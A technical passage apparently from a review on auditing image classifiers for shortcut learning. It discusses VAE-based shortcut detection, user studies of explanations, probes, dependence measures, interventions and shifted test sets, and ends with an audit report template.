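One way to make noticing easier is to narrow down where the viewer has to look. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller and colleagues train a $\beta$-VAE on a dataset without its labels, then use the labels to rank the coordinates of the code by two scores:

$$\mathrm{MPWD}_j = \max_{c,\,c'}\; W\big(p(z_j \mid y=c),\; p(z_j \mid y=c')\big), \qquad \mathrm{pred}_j = \sum_c |\theta_{jc}|$$

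The first score is the largest difference between any two classes in how coordinate $j$ is distributed, measured by the Wasserstein distance $W$. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, two bell curves with the same spread and means of 0 and 2 are 2 apart. For the second score, Müller and colleagues freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on the codes, and add up the absolute values of the weights $\theta$ it gives to coordinate $j$.

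A person then inspects the coordinates with the highest scores. The researchers take the code of a real image, move one coordinate from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset, and decode the results. Because the other coordinates stay fixed, the viewer can concentrate on what changes. The researchers also look up the real images with the most extreme values, which helps them catch details the decoder added.

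They tried this on six datasets. The table shows where the coordinate that held the shortcut came in each ranking.

| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof, genuine or fake speech | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| ColoredMNIST, a version with five colours | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
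| COVID-19, chest X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

The lemon shortcut was new. The dataset has 2,533 photographs in three classes: good lemons, bad lemons and empty background. When the researchers varied one coordinate, the lemon appeared closer or further away. Real photographs at the two extremes confirmed that bad lemons were mostly photographed close up and good ones mostly from further away. The coordinate ranked first by distance between classes, which may partly reflect the empty-background class because the score uses the two classes that differ most. This doesn't affect the evidence from the real photographs.

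The top three dimensions were always enough to reveal the shortcut, which is encouraging. But all six datasets contained a shortcut, so we can't tell how often the top three dimensions would suggest one in a dataset that has none. Researchers also already knew about five of the shortcuts, and for the lemons, three dimensions were nearly a third of the code.

The ranking works best if each shortcut sits mostly in one coordinate. A trait that shifts the code by 2 along a single coordinate gets a distance of about 2. If the same shift is spread equally over 16 coordinates, each moves by only 0.5, and all of them might miss the top of the list. Müller and colleagues report that the method still works when two traits share a coordinate, as in the X-rays, where the appearance of the lungs could change along with the patient's position. For each dataset they used the largest $\beta$ at which every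 coordinate still varied about as much as the bell curve, so they chose it without tuning by eye or using any information about the shortcuts.

The method finds correlations in a dataset. It doesn't show which features a given classifier uses, because the $\beta$-VAE has no connection to the classifier being audited, and the linear classifier in the second score is a new one trained for the ranking. The heat maps that Müller and colleagues made for an ordinary network are closer to an audit. For bad lemons, they marked brown patches on the fruit, which are a legitimate sign of poor quality. For good lemons, they mostly marked the background, which is consistent with the network using either the zoom level or something else about the background. An auditor with a divided VAE could adapt the ranking by moving one coordinate of $z_1$ at a time and ordering the coordinates by how much the $z_1$-classifier's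 output changes.

### Who decides that a trait is a shortcut

Müller and colleagues argue that the last step, judging whether a correlation is legitimate, needs a person. They make this point against Chroma-VAE, which separates the shortcut from the rest without human input. In their view, a model learns from statistics alone and has little information about the world beyond its dataset and task, which may be necessary for that judgment. The lemon photographs, for example, don't show whether the camera on a sorting machine will always be at the same distance from the fruit.

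Attempts to automate the judgement of which correlations are illegitimate tend to move it to an earlier stage. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a "teacher" accepts or discards pairs of an image and its edited version. In most of the experiments, the teacher is a second network trained on data from which the researchers had removed the artificial correlation, so they had already decided that this correlation was illegitimate.

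Interpreting generated images may also require more than one kind of expertise. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes a system that generates images to show which visible features of eye photographs and chest X-rays are associated with patients' demographics or illnesses. Its output is a source of hypotheses, and the review recommends that experts from several disciplines consider them because social and cultural factors may complicate interpretation.

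Müller and colleagues write that their method lets a judge identify shortcuts "effortlessly", but they report no user study, so the claim remains untested. Other researchers have run tests with human viewers, though with different kinds of explanation.

### Viewers of counterfactual images

A *counterfactual* is an edited version of an image that gets a different output from the classifier. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether counterfactuals help people find a classifier's biases. They generated pictures of two animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. When the leg position was ambiguous, they made colour informative, with more red Stretchies and more blue Peekies. Block shape was also correlated with leg position but added no information about the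 label. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

The classifier was an invertible network, like the one Jacobsen and colleagues used. It turns an image $x$ into features $\varphi(x)$ and computes its output as $w^{\top}\varphi(x) + b$. To make a counterfactual, Sixt and colleagues move the features along the classifier's own weights and run the network backwards:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big)$$

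This changes the output by exactly $\alpha\, w^{\top} w$.

They divided 240 people equally among three kinds of explanation. One group saw rows of counterfactuals. Another saw only a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted into five columns from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". The third saw images with regions highlighted to show "concepts" that an algorithm had found inside the network. Everyone judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 192 remained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and how often changing each attribute changed the classifier's prediction.

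| Attribute | Predictions changed (%) | Counterfactuals | Image grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7 | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | 7.1 | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 3.9 | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background colour | 2.6 | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 3.5 (rotation), 3.6 (bending) | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

People who saw concepts did worse than guessing. The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant ($P = 0.44$). Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but also led more people to blame the background. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons.

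The participants' written answers explain the errors about the background. Its colour changed very slightly along the rows, by 0.045 on a scale where the animal's colour changed by 0.44. Of the participants who mentioned the background, 29 saw no change and 21 saw one, and 12 of those 21 concluded that the background was relevant. It's debatable whether they were wrong, because changing the background altered 2.6% of predictions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. The difference is that changes in shape pushed the output fairly consistently one way, while changes in the background pushed it either way at random.

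Many participants expected every image to support a hypothesis. They dismissed colour because some Stretchies were blue, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Someone who reads partial reconstructions this way would dismiss a trait that appears in nine out of ten samples.

The study is only a limited guide to partial reconstructions. Its participants never had to name anything, because the researchers gave them the five attributes. The counterfactuals also changed gradually and mostly in relevant ways, whereas a partial reconstruction replaces half of the code at once. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual ideally change a single concept, so that people can interpret it. By that standard, partial reconstructions are hard to interpret, and viewers will probably do worse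 with them. The result for the image grid is more directly useful. Sorting real photographs by the classifier's output takes almost no effort, so an auditor should try it before training a generator.

### Viewers who don't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when nobody mentions the shortcut. They trained classifiers on images in which an artificial signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) marked one class. To confirm that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images from other classes and required the prediction to switch to the marked class more than 85% of the time. For the clean control models, the prediction had to switch less than 10% of the time.

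In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Clean model, uninformed | Clean model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
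|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map of influential pixels (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity to chosen concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the shortcut models with any explanation. Informed participants rejected them only with TCAV, which requires someone to supply the concept to test. The explanations had some effect, since uninformed participants rated the shortcut models 3 with an explanation and 4 without one. But those who saw influential training images also rated the clean models 3, so they may have become more doubtful in general.

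Whether people recommend a model is also a poor measure of what they notice. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study may likewise have seen the tag and recommended the model anyway.

In a separate experiment without participants, the researchers compared heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the simplest kind of heat map and the dog breeds, average similarity was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for clean models that didn't. Someone who saw only a clean model's heat map would therefore have had good reason to suspect that the model relied on the tag.

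Searching for concepts automatically did not solve the problem either. Adebayo and colleagues tried an algorithm that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and takes a more favourable view of them. Its full title claims that some may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Even if they are, a good score would mean that an explanation contains evidence of the shortcut, which a person could still overlook.

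Adebayo and colleagues tested no generated images, but one of their main obstacles also applies to partial reconstructions. To confirm a tag with a heat map, someone has to look at an image that contains the tag. If 1% of photographs have a tag, 20 randomly chosen originals will all lack it about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). Partial reconstructions may help. If the auditor keeps one face's $z_2$ and draws many random values for $z_1$, a tag that the decoder can draw should occasionally appear even though the original has none. A tag that appears in only some reconstructions of the same face is probably easier to notice than one among many different photographs.

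### Dermatologists reading generated images

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) came closer to an open-ended search. They audited five classifiers built to distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes, including two from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained generators that turn a photograph of a skin lesion into two versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one it labels malignant. Two dermatologists then independently recorded how the versions differed.

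For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list of traits to make the remaining pairs quicker to score, though the dermatologists could still add new traits. The pairs came in random order with the five classifiers mixed together, and the dermatologists didn't know which version was the malignant one. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 pairs (192 photographs for each of five classifiers) come to about 24 hours of work per person.

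The difference the dermatologists recorded most often was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also look for when they diagnose. They also recorded traits nobody had suggested to them, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole image. Pinker images got more benign predictions from the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant ones from another, Scanoma. The dermatologists didn't know which classifier they were looking at, so a general tendency to see pink could not have produced this pattern. When the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 real photographs, the predictions moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes implied.

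The team also checked the generator for false alarms. They trained a classifier on images without any red dots, then trained generators for it on images where every melanoma had a red dot in the corner. A generator of the older design altered the dot as it changed the prediction, so a viewer would have concluded that the classifier used the dot, though nothing in its training would have taught it to. The team's revised design left the dot alone.

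We can't tell how many shortcuts the dermatologists missed, because there was no complete list to check against. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook patterns peculiar to a classifier. Their screening may also have removed shortcuts that look like artefacts, because they discarded images with visual artefacts and kept a photograph only if its generated versions passed for all five classifiers. It was also hard to name what a classifier was using. When the skin around a lesion became darker, the images could not show whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to lighting.

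The procedure carries over to partial reconstructions almost unchanged, except that viewers look for what the samples have in common instead of how two images differ. The findings may be less reliable, though. DeGrave and colleagues trained their generators to change only what affects the prediction, but a code that keeps $z_1$ also preserves traits that only the decoder needs, so viewers will name more traits that the classifier ignores.

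No published study seems to have directly tested viewers on partial reconstructions. Recent user studies mostly give participants a reason to suspect a shortcut, or measure something other than whether they can name one. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read a warning about a wolf classifier that relies on snow, then mark which of the displayed concepts are spurious. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a husky-or-wolf test in which 84 people saw explanations for five images, then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new ones. Someone could predict these answers well without being able to name the shortcut.

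*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to free naming. Its 21 initial participants saw five example images for each of two units in a model of bird photographs, with the active regions marked, and had to work out what each unit responds to. The answers were bare branches and water, both of which could be shortcuts for a bird's species. The experiment took participants 25 minutes on average and covered only two units, which the researchers had already picked out.

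### Organising the search

An auditor can start as DeGrave and colleagues did, by asking viewers who know of no suspected shortcut to describe the samples independently, in their own words. Each trait they describe is only a candidate shortcut, so other viewers should then score it blind on new originals, using the same kind of counts as for a known trait.

Having several viewers helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If each viewer has a 30% chance of noticing a trait, and they work independently, at least one of five will notice it 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). In Sixt and colleagues' counterfactual group, 21% wrongly judged the background relevant. At that error rate, at least one of five viewers would do so 69% of the time. Requiring at least two viewers to agree would reduce false alarms to 28%, but it would also reduce the chance of finding the real trait to 47%. So it seems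 better to keep every candidate for the blind scoring, as long as there are enough new originals to test them all.

Control models show how much the viewers' reports depend on the classifier. Once someone has named a trait, the auditor can train a second classifier on data in which the trait no longer correlates with the label, and check that adding the trait to images rarely changes this control's predictions. Viewers then score a mix of samples from both classifiers. If the trait is just as constant in the control's samples, its constancy is not evidence that the audited classifier uses it. The generator may be adding the trait, or both classifiers' codes may store it for some other reason.

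The opposite control tests whether viewers miss a shortcut that is there. The auditor plants a tag or a faint blur in a copy of the training data, trains a classifier that relies on it, and shows viewers its samples without mentioning the shortcut. If none of them finds it, their failure to find a shortcut in the audited classifier is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

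## Testing a visual finding with measurements and interventions

Even after viewers have named a trait and counted how often it appears in new samples, the auditor has learned only about images that a decoder generated. Five further checks can connect the finding to the classifier. The weakest needs only the trained model and some photographs, while the strongest need photographs in which somebody has changed the trait.

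### Encoding the samples again

The classifier should respond to a partial reconstruction that keeps $z_1$ just as it does to the original. To check this, the auditor feeds the sample $\tilde{x}_1$ back through the encoder and measures how far the kept half has moved:

$$r = \frac{\lVert \mu(\tilde{x}_1)_1 - \mu(x)_1 \rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lVert \mu(x')_1 - \mu(x)_1 \rVert}$$

The denominator is the average distance to other real photographs $x'$. If $r$ is near 0, the kept half is almost unchanged. If $r$ is near 1, the sample is no closer to its original than a random photograph is. The auditor should also compute $r$ for ordinary reconstructions, because a VAE's blur can change the code even when nobody has replaced any of it.

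A raw distance between codes means little without a typical distance to divide it by. Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, trained a generator of retinal photographs that keeps age, camera and patient identity in separate parts of its code. (This is a different Müller from the one who ranked the dimensions of a $\beta$-VAE.) An encoder recovered the code from each generated image with an average squared error of 0.025 for a plain generator and 0.031 for one trained to keep the parts independent. It is hard to say whether 0.031 is small, because the paper doesn't give the distance between the codes of two different eyes. The error is also averaged over the whole code, so the encoder could recover one part badly even if the average is low.

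Re-encoding is most informative when a trait varies across samples. Suppose two samples both re-encode to the original's $z_1$, but only one has a blue square. The classifier's only input is $z_1$, so it must give the two images nearly the same output. As with metamers, some other difference between the images might be cancelling the square's effect, so the auditor needs many such pairs. If the trait is constant across samples, re-encoding confirms only that the encoder and decoder are consistent about what $z_1$ holds.

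In the retinal study, Müller and colleagues tested their samples with an image classifier that sorted eyes into three age groups and was right for 70% of ordinary reconstructions. After they swapped the age parts of the codes between eyes, the classifier's answer matched the donor's age group 66% of the time and the original patient's 40% of the time, with chance at 37%. They take the 40% as evidence that the other parts contain no age information, but it shows only that the generator uses the age part when the parts differ. The result would be the same if another part held a copy of the patient's age that the generator did not use.

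### Reading the trait from each half

A probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen codes, can find such a copy because it doesn't depend on the generator. The auditor trains one probe on $z_1$ and another on $z_2$, using images in which the trait is unrelated to the label. Otherwise a probe could guess the square from hair colour.

Both linear and nonlinear probes are needed to cover the likely cases. Suppose one of 64 coordinates is $+0.1$ for faces with a square and $-0.1$ for faces without one, while the other 63 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A nearest-neighbour rule will miss the square because it compares whole codes, and the other coordinates add about 126 to the squared distance between two faces, while the coordinate that marks the square adds only 0.04. A linear probe can give that coordinate a large weight and detect the square perfectly. But if a code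 has only two or three coordinates and marks the trait by being far from zero in either direction, a linear probe can fail where a nearest-neighbour rule succeeds.

Müller and colleagues trained encoders to store age or ethnicity in one part of the code and the camera in another, then used a nearest-neighbour probe to test how well each part identified the camera. When training did not penalise the parts for sharing information, the probe's accuracy was 28 percentage points above chance from the age part and 45 points above chance from the corresponding camera part. With ethnicity, it was 44 points above chance from the ethnicity part and 47 from the camera part. A classifier that reads the ethnicity part could therefore learn to rely on the camera.

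#### Measuring dependence without labels

Probes need labels for the trait. A dependence measure needs only the codes, and estimates whether the two halves share any information at all. Müller and colleagues use *distance correlation*. For $n$ images, let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between images $i$ and $j$ in $z_1$, and $b_{ij}$ their distance in $z_2$. Subtracting each row's and column's average from these tables, and adding back the overall average, gives $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$. Then

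$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 \;\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when images that are far apart in one half also tend to be far apart in the other. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the two halves are independent, so it detects nonlinear relationships that an ordinary correlation misses.

An auditor can't tell from a high distance correlation which trait the halves share, or whether the sharing is a fault. Colour and digit are correlated in ColoredMNIST, so even a perfect split of the two would leave the halves dependent. A low value can mean that one half holds almost no information. When the retinal team weighted the distance correlation penalty too heavily, they could barely predict age even from the age part.

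The estimate also needs enough images. Training batches of 8 or 64 were too small to remove camera information from a four-number age part, and batches of 512 seemed too small once the two parts had 16 and 48 numbers. An auditor who only wants to measure dependence can use thousands of images, then repeat the estimate after shuffling the $z_2$ codes across images. The shuffled value shows how much apparent dependence comes from the sample size alone.

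#### When a readable trait makes no difference

*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods on chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a woman without the disease or a man with it. One half of the code was meant for the disease and the other for sex. Without any penalty, a probe on the disease half predicted sex correctly 76.5% of the time and the disease only 71.8%.

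Penalising distance correlation barely changed the first figure (75.7%). Penalising an estimate of mutual information reduced it to 56.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That estimate comes from a network trained to tell real pairs of halves from shuffled ones. The estimate is a lower bound, so a low value may only mean that the network is weak. The auditor should therefore still run the probes.

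The larger follow-up, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, shows how little a probe can reveal about what a classifier uses. In one of its tasks, a classifier learns to separate low digits from high ones using training data in which most low digits have thin strokes and most high digits have thick ones. The table compares how well a probe could read stroke thickness from $z_1$ with how well the $z_1$-classifier recognised digits after the correlation was reversed.

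| Training method | Thickness read from $z_1$ (%) | Digit AUROC, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 0.88 |
| Rebalanced data | 84 | 0.97 |
| Rebalanced data, maximum mean discrepancy | 98 | 0.97 |
| Rebalanced data, distance correlation | 52 | 0.98 |

Rebalancing means repeating the rare combinations of digit and thickness during training so that thickness no longer predicts the digit. In the third row, the probe could read thickness almost perfectly, yet reversing the correlation did the classifier little harm. An auditor who relied only on the probe would have rejected both this classifier and the ordinary one.

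The third row also has a penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, that was supposed to make the halves independent. According to the paper's formula, it compares the overall distribution of codes in $z_1$ with that in $z_2$. It would be close to zero if one half were an exact copy of the other, so in this form it doesn't measure dependence. The paper suggests that the penalty's poor results may come from sensitivity to how the features are distributed, but its failure to measure dependence seems a simpler explanation.

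### Changing the trait in real images

A probe may succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies the trait. The auditor can avoid this problem by changing only the trait in a real image and comparing the codes before and after.

Yang and colleagues used ColoredMNIST to measure how much each of the 32 coordinates changes with colour. They flipped every colour in a copy of the training set, encoded both versions, and averaged each coordinate's absolute change over all the images. They conclude that $z_2$ contains minimal colour information because its coordinates changed less than those in $z_1$.

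Comparing single coordinates isn't enough to support that conclusion, because $z_2$ has 24 of them and $z_1$ has 8. If each $z_2$ coordinate moved a third as far as each $z_1$ coordinate, $z_2$ as a whole would still move $\tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{24/8} \approx 58\%$ as far. Scale also matters, because a change of 0.1 is small for a coordinate that ranges from $-3$ to $3$ across the dataset but large for one that ranges from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. A better comparison would divide each change by the coordinate's usual spread and report how far each half moves as a whole.

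Absolute changes also omit direction. If turning a red digit green always raises the same coordinate, even a linear classifier can use that coordinate to recover the colour. If the coordinate rises for some digits and falls for others, a classifier would also need information about the digit. A control edit, such as moving the digit by one pixel, would show how much the code changes when the colour stays the same.

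The encoder has to be able to handle the edited image. Colour flips are safe because the training data contain every digit in both colours. Adding a square to a picture of a dark-haired person is riskier. No such picture occurred in training, so the code may change partly because the image is unusual.

If $z_1$ moves, it encodes the trait. The classifier may still ignore the direction in which it moved.

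### Measuring the classifier's response

To find out whether the classifier uses the trait, the auditor makes the same edit and records the classifier's output. For the blue square, this means pasting it onto faces that lack it and removing it from faces that have it. Both edits are needed because a classifier that accepts either blond hair or a square as sufficient won't change its answer when a blond person loses the square, but will when a dark-haired person gains one. The log-odds of "blond" are a better measure than the probability, which can hardly rise once it is close to 1.

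Many traits are hard to edit in pixels. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) edit the classifier's activations instead. They freeze the classifier and train an invertible network $T$, the kind Rombach and colleagues used to change single traits of a face, on its activations. $T$ turns the activations into a code with one group of numbers for each trait and one for everything else. When two training images share a trait, their codes should be strongly correlated in that trait's group and uncorrelated in all the others.

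Then they vary one group, $\tilde{z}_k$, and leave the others alone. They use a random walk, which in its usual form is

$$\tilde{z}_{k,t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{z}_{k,t} + \sigma W_t$$

where $W_t$ is a new draw from a standard bell curve. The factor $1-\gamma$ pulls the values back towards the centre, so they stay within the range that real images produce. After each step, they use $T^{-1}$ to convert the groups back into activations, run the rest of the classifier, and record its output. The measurement needs neither a decoder nor a viewer.

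In a classifier that recognised randomly coloured digits with about 97% accuracy, varying the digit group changed the predictions, but varying the colour group hardly affected them. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise animal faces was insensitive to greyscale, but its predictions often changed when the roundness of the contours varied.

The result depends on whether each group contains only what its name suggests. Esser and colleagues defined roundness with two sketches, one mostly of round curves and one mostly of angular lines. A style-transfer program redrew the training images in both styles. Any other difference between the sketches, such as line density, could end up in the same group as roundness.

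Correlated traits cause a similar problem. When the researchers added beards to faces by moving their autoencoder codes in the average direction from beardless to bearded faces, the apparent gender also changed in three of four examples. If a classifier responded to that edit, the auditor couldn't tell whether the classifier was using the beard or the apparent gender. The auditor should decode some of the edited codes and look for unintended changes, or train on pairs that differ only in that trait.

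### Testing on shifted data

Edits show that the classifier responds to a trait, and a test set that changes the correlation between the trait and the label shows how many errors this causes. The test should reverse the correlation as well as remove it, because a classifier that relies on the trait can still score well when the correlation is only removed. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* includes a dataset of retinal scans. Most training scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, had an artificial frequency filter applied. An ordinary network scored an AUROC of 0.99 on test scans without the filter, but 0.74 when the filter appeared mostly on scans without drusen.

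The drop can be larger with a natural shortcut. In their 2024 chest X-ray study, Müller and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.985 for the ordinary network on held-out images with the same link between sex and disease as the training data. When the link was reversed, the AUROC fell to 0.458, which is worse than guessing.

#### Colour and digits

In the ColoredMNIST experiment, Yang and colleagues tested their classifiers on ordinary data, where colour matches the label 90% of the time, and on shifted data, where it matches 10% of the time.

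| Classifier | Ordinary test (%) | Shifted test (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$-classifier | 89.0 | 14.5 | 74.5 |
| $z_2$-classifier | 72.5 | 72.4 | 0.1 |
| Trained on black-and-white digits | 60.8 | 65.6 | −4.8 |
| Perfect use of the digit alone | 75 | 75 | 0 |

A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose a classifier goes by colour in a share $c$ of the images and by the digit in the rest, and is right with probability $a$ when it goes by the digit. Then

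$$\text{ordinary} = 0.9c + a(1-c), \qquad \text{shifted} = 0.1c + a(1-c),$$

and the difference is $0.8c$. For the $z_1$-classifier this gives $c \approx 0.93$ and $a \approx 75\%$, which is the ceiling for digits. It therefore behaves as if it uses colour for about 93% of the images. This fits the samples, in which keeping $z_1$ preserved colour but not the digit. For the $z_2$-classifier, $c$ is close to zero. That is fairly strong evidence, since colour predicted the label better than the digit did in its training data, which would have favoured any usable trace of colour in $z_2$.

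Low accuracy alone doesn't prove leakage. The classifier in the black-and-white row never saw colour, yet it is about 10 points below the ceiling on the shifted test. Poor training or a lack of information about the digit can also lower accuracy. Leakage should make the classifier better when colour helps and worse when colour misleads, so the auditor should look at the difference in accuracy between the two tests.

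Small differences are hard to interpret, though. The black-and-white classifier could not respond to the change in colour, but its accuracy still changed by 4.8 points. Something else must vary between the two measurements, so the 0.1 difference for $z_2$ is probably less precise than it looks.

#### The blue square

For the blue square there are three test sets, and a useful comparison with a classifier trained without the shortcut.

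| Classifier | Square on every blond face (%) | No squares (%) | Square on every non-blond face (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$-classifier | 99.64 | 92.33 | 6.03 |
| $z_2$-classifier | 95.57 | 91.82 | 87.24 |
| Trained without the shortcut | 95.58 | 94.57 | 92.07 |

The $z_1$-classifier's score of 6.03% confirms that it uses the square, as the samples suggested. But the samples gave little sign that $z_1$ also held other information about hair colour. About 13% of CelebA's test faces are blond, so always answering "not blond" would score about 87% on faces without squares. The $z_1$-classifier scored 92.33% on them, so it must have recognised at least two in five of the blond faces.

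Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the $z_2$-classifier. It is less accurate than the classifier trained without the shortcut on two of the test sets, so they infer that some useful features went into $z_1$ and were missing from $z_2$. The two classifiers are equally accurate on the first test set, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the $z_2$-classifier got no unfair help from the square.

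I doubt the second inference. If missing features were the only problem, the $z_2$-classifier should fall short by about the same amount on all three sets, because only the squares differ. Instead, it falls short by 0.01 points when the square helps, 2.75 when it is absent and 4.83 when it misleads. I would expect this pattern if $z_2$ also held a faint trace of the square, which made up for the missing features on the first set. The pattern could also be chance, since the figures don't include the spread across training runs. Testing whether a probe can detect the square from $z_2$ would help settle the question.

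#### Smiling faces and chest X-rays

Other results are too close to guessing for the images to settle much. Yang and colleagues write that the samples for their benchmarks "visually confirm that the desired invariances have been learnt". In one task, the label was whether annotators had called a face attractive, and smiling was the shortcut. The $z_2$-classifier was right only 53.1% of the time in its worst group, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is much better than the ordinary classifier's 21.5%, but we can't tell from it whether $z_2$ still contains information about smiling or has too little about attractiveness.

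The images and the accuracy are compatible because a half can be free of the shortcut but still of little use. To tell the explanations apart, the auditor could probe $z_2$ for smiling and measure how the $z_2$-classifier responds when only the smile changes. The auditor could also measure how well a classifier trained on balanced data can predict such a subjective label.

For the chest X-rays, the $z_2$-classifier was 57.8% accurate in its worst group and 59.9% on average, while the ordinary classifier was 10.3% accurate in its worst group. Yang and colleagues argue that the better worst-group accuracy shows that the model isolated the shortcut in $z_1$. But random guessing would be about 50% accurate in every group, so most of the improvement could have come from discarding information. The small gap between the $z_2$-classifier's worst-group and average accuracy is encouraging, since heavy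 reliance on the hospital's background artefacts should favour some groups over others, but random guessing would also produce no gap.

Even a convincing test on shifted data covers only the shortcut that the testers reversed. A classifier can rely on several shortcuts at once, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* warns that a model may switch to another when training removes its reliance on the first.

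### Heat maps as a second visual check

Yang and colleagues also support their samples with Grad-CAM, the heat-map method they used on classifiers with narrow layers. It takes maps showing where each feature detector in a convolutional layer responded, weights each map by how strongly a chosen output depends on it, and adds them up. That output is usually a class score, but for the divided code they used the gradients of $\mu(x)_1$ and $\mu(x)_2$ instead.

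For a blond person with the square, the heat map for $z_1$ was strongest around the square. The map for $z_2$ spread over other regions, including parts of the hair. Grad-CAM doesn't involve the decoder, so this is useful support. If the decoder had just added the square to every sample by default, we wouldn't expect the heat map for $z_1$ to centre on it.

Otherwise, these maps have the same weaknesses as the samples. Someone has to interpret them, and a few examples can't show that a trait is absent. The maps also show what influences the code, which isn't necessarily what influences the classifier's output. Each half has 64 coordinates, so the map may depend on how their gradients are combined, and effects with opposite signs can cancel out.

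A heat map shows where the network responds but not what it responds to. In ColoredMNIST, colour and digit occupy the same pixels, so a map centred on the digit can't show which of them the network uses. A heat map also can't reveal a shortcut that is missing from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues' text-tag experiment showed that heat maps can look much the same whether or not a model relies on the shortcut. Agreement between a heat map and the samples is a reason to run the measurements but shouldn't replace them.

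### Reporting an audit

A short report should list the checks the auditor ran, including any whose results conflicted with the images. The template below has an example column for the blue square, filled in from what Yang and colleagues published.

| Entry | What to report | Blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Which classifier, which half or layer it reads, and how the auditor chose the split | $z_1$-classifier, 64 of 128 coordinates |
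| Claim | The trait, and whether the classifier encodes, uses or ignores it | $z_1$ holds the square and $z_2$ largely doesn't |
| Samples | Counts from originals with and without the trait, and what the raters knew | Samples from four originals, no counts |
| Re-encoding | Movement of the kept half, relative to the distance between photographs | None |
| Probes | Linear and nonlinear accuracy on each half, with chance level, on balanced data | None |
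| Edits | Movement of each half and change in the output, with a control edit | None (code movement for ColoredMNIST only) |
| Shifted test | Accuracy with the shortcut helpful, absent and reversed, beside a classifier trained without it | 99.64%, 92.33% and 6.03% for $z_1$; 95.57%, 91.82% and 87.24% for $z_2$ |
| Repeats | Number of training runs and the spread between them | No spread given |
| Open explanations | Other accounts that fit the results, and the check that would separate them | $z_2$ may hold a trace of the square; probe it |
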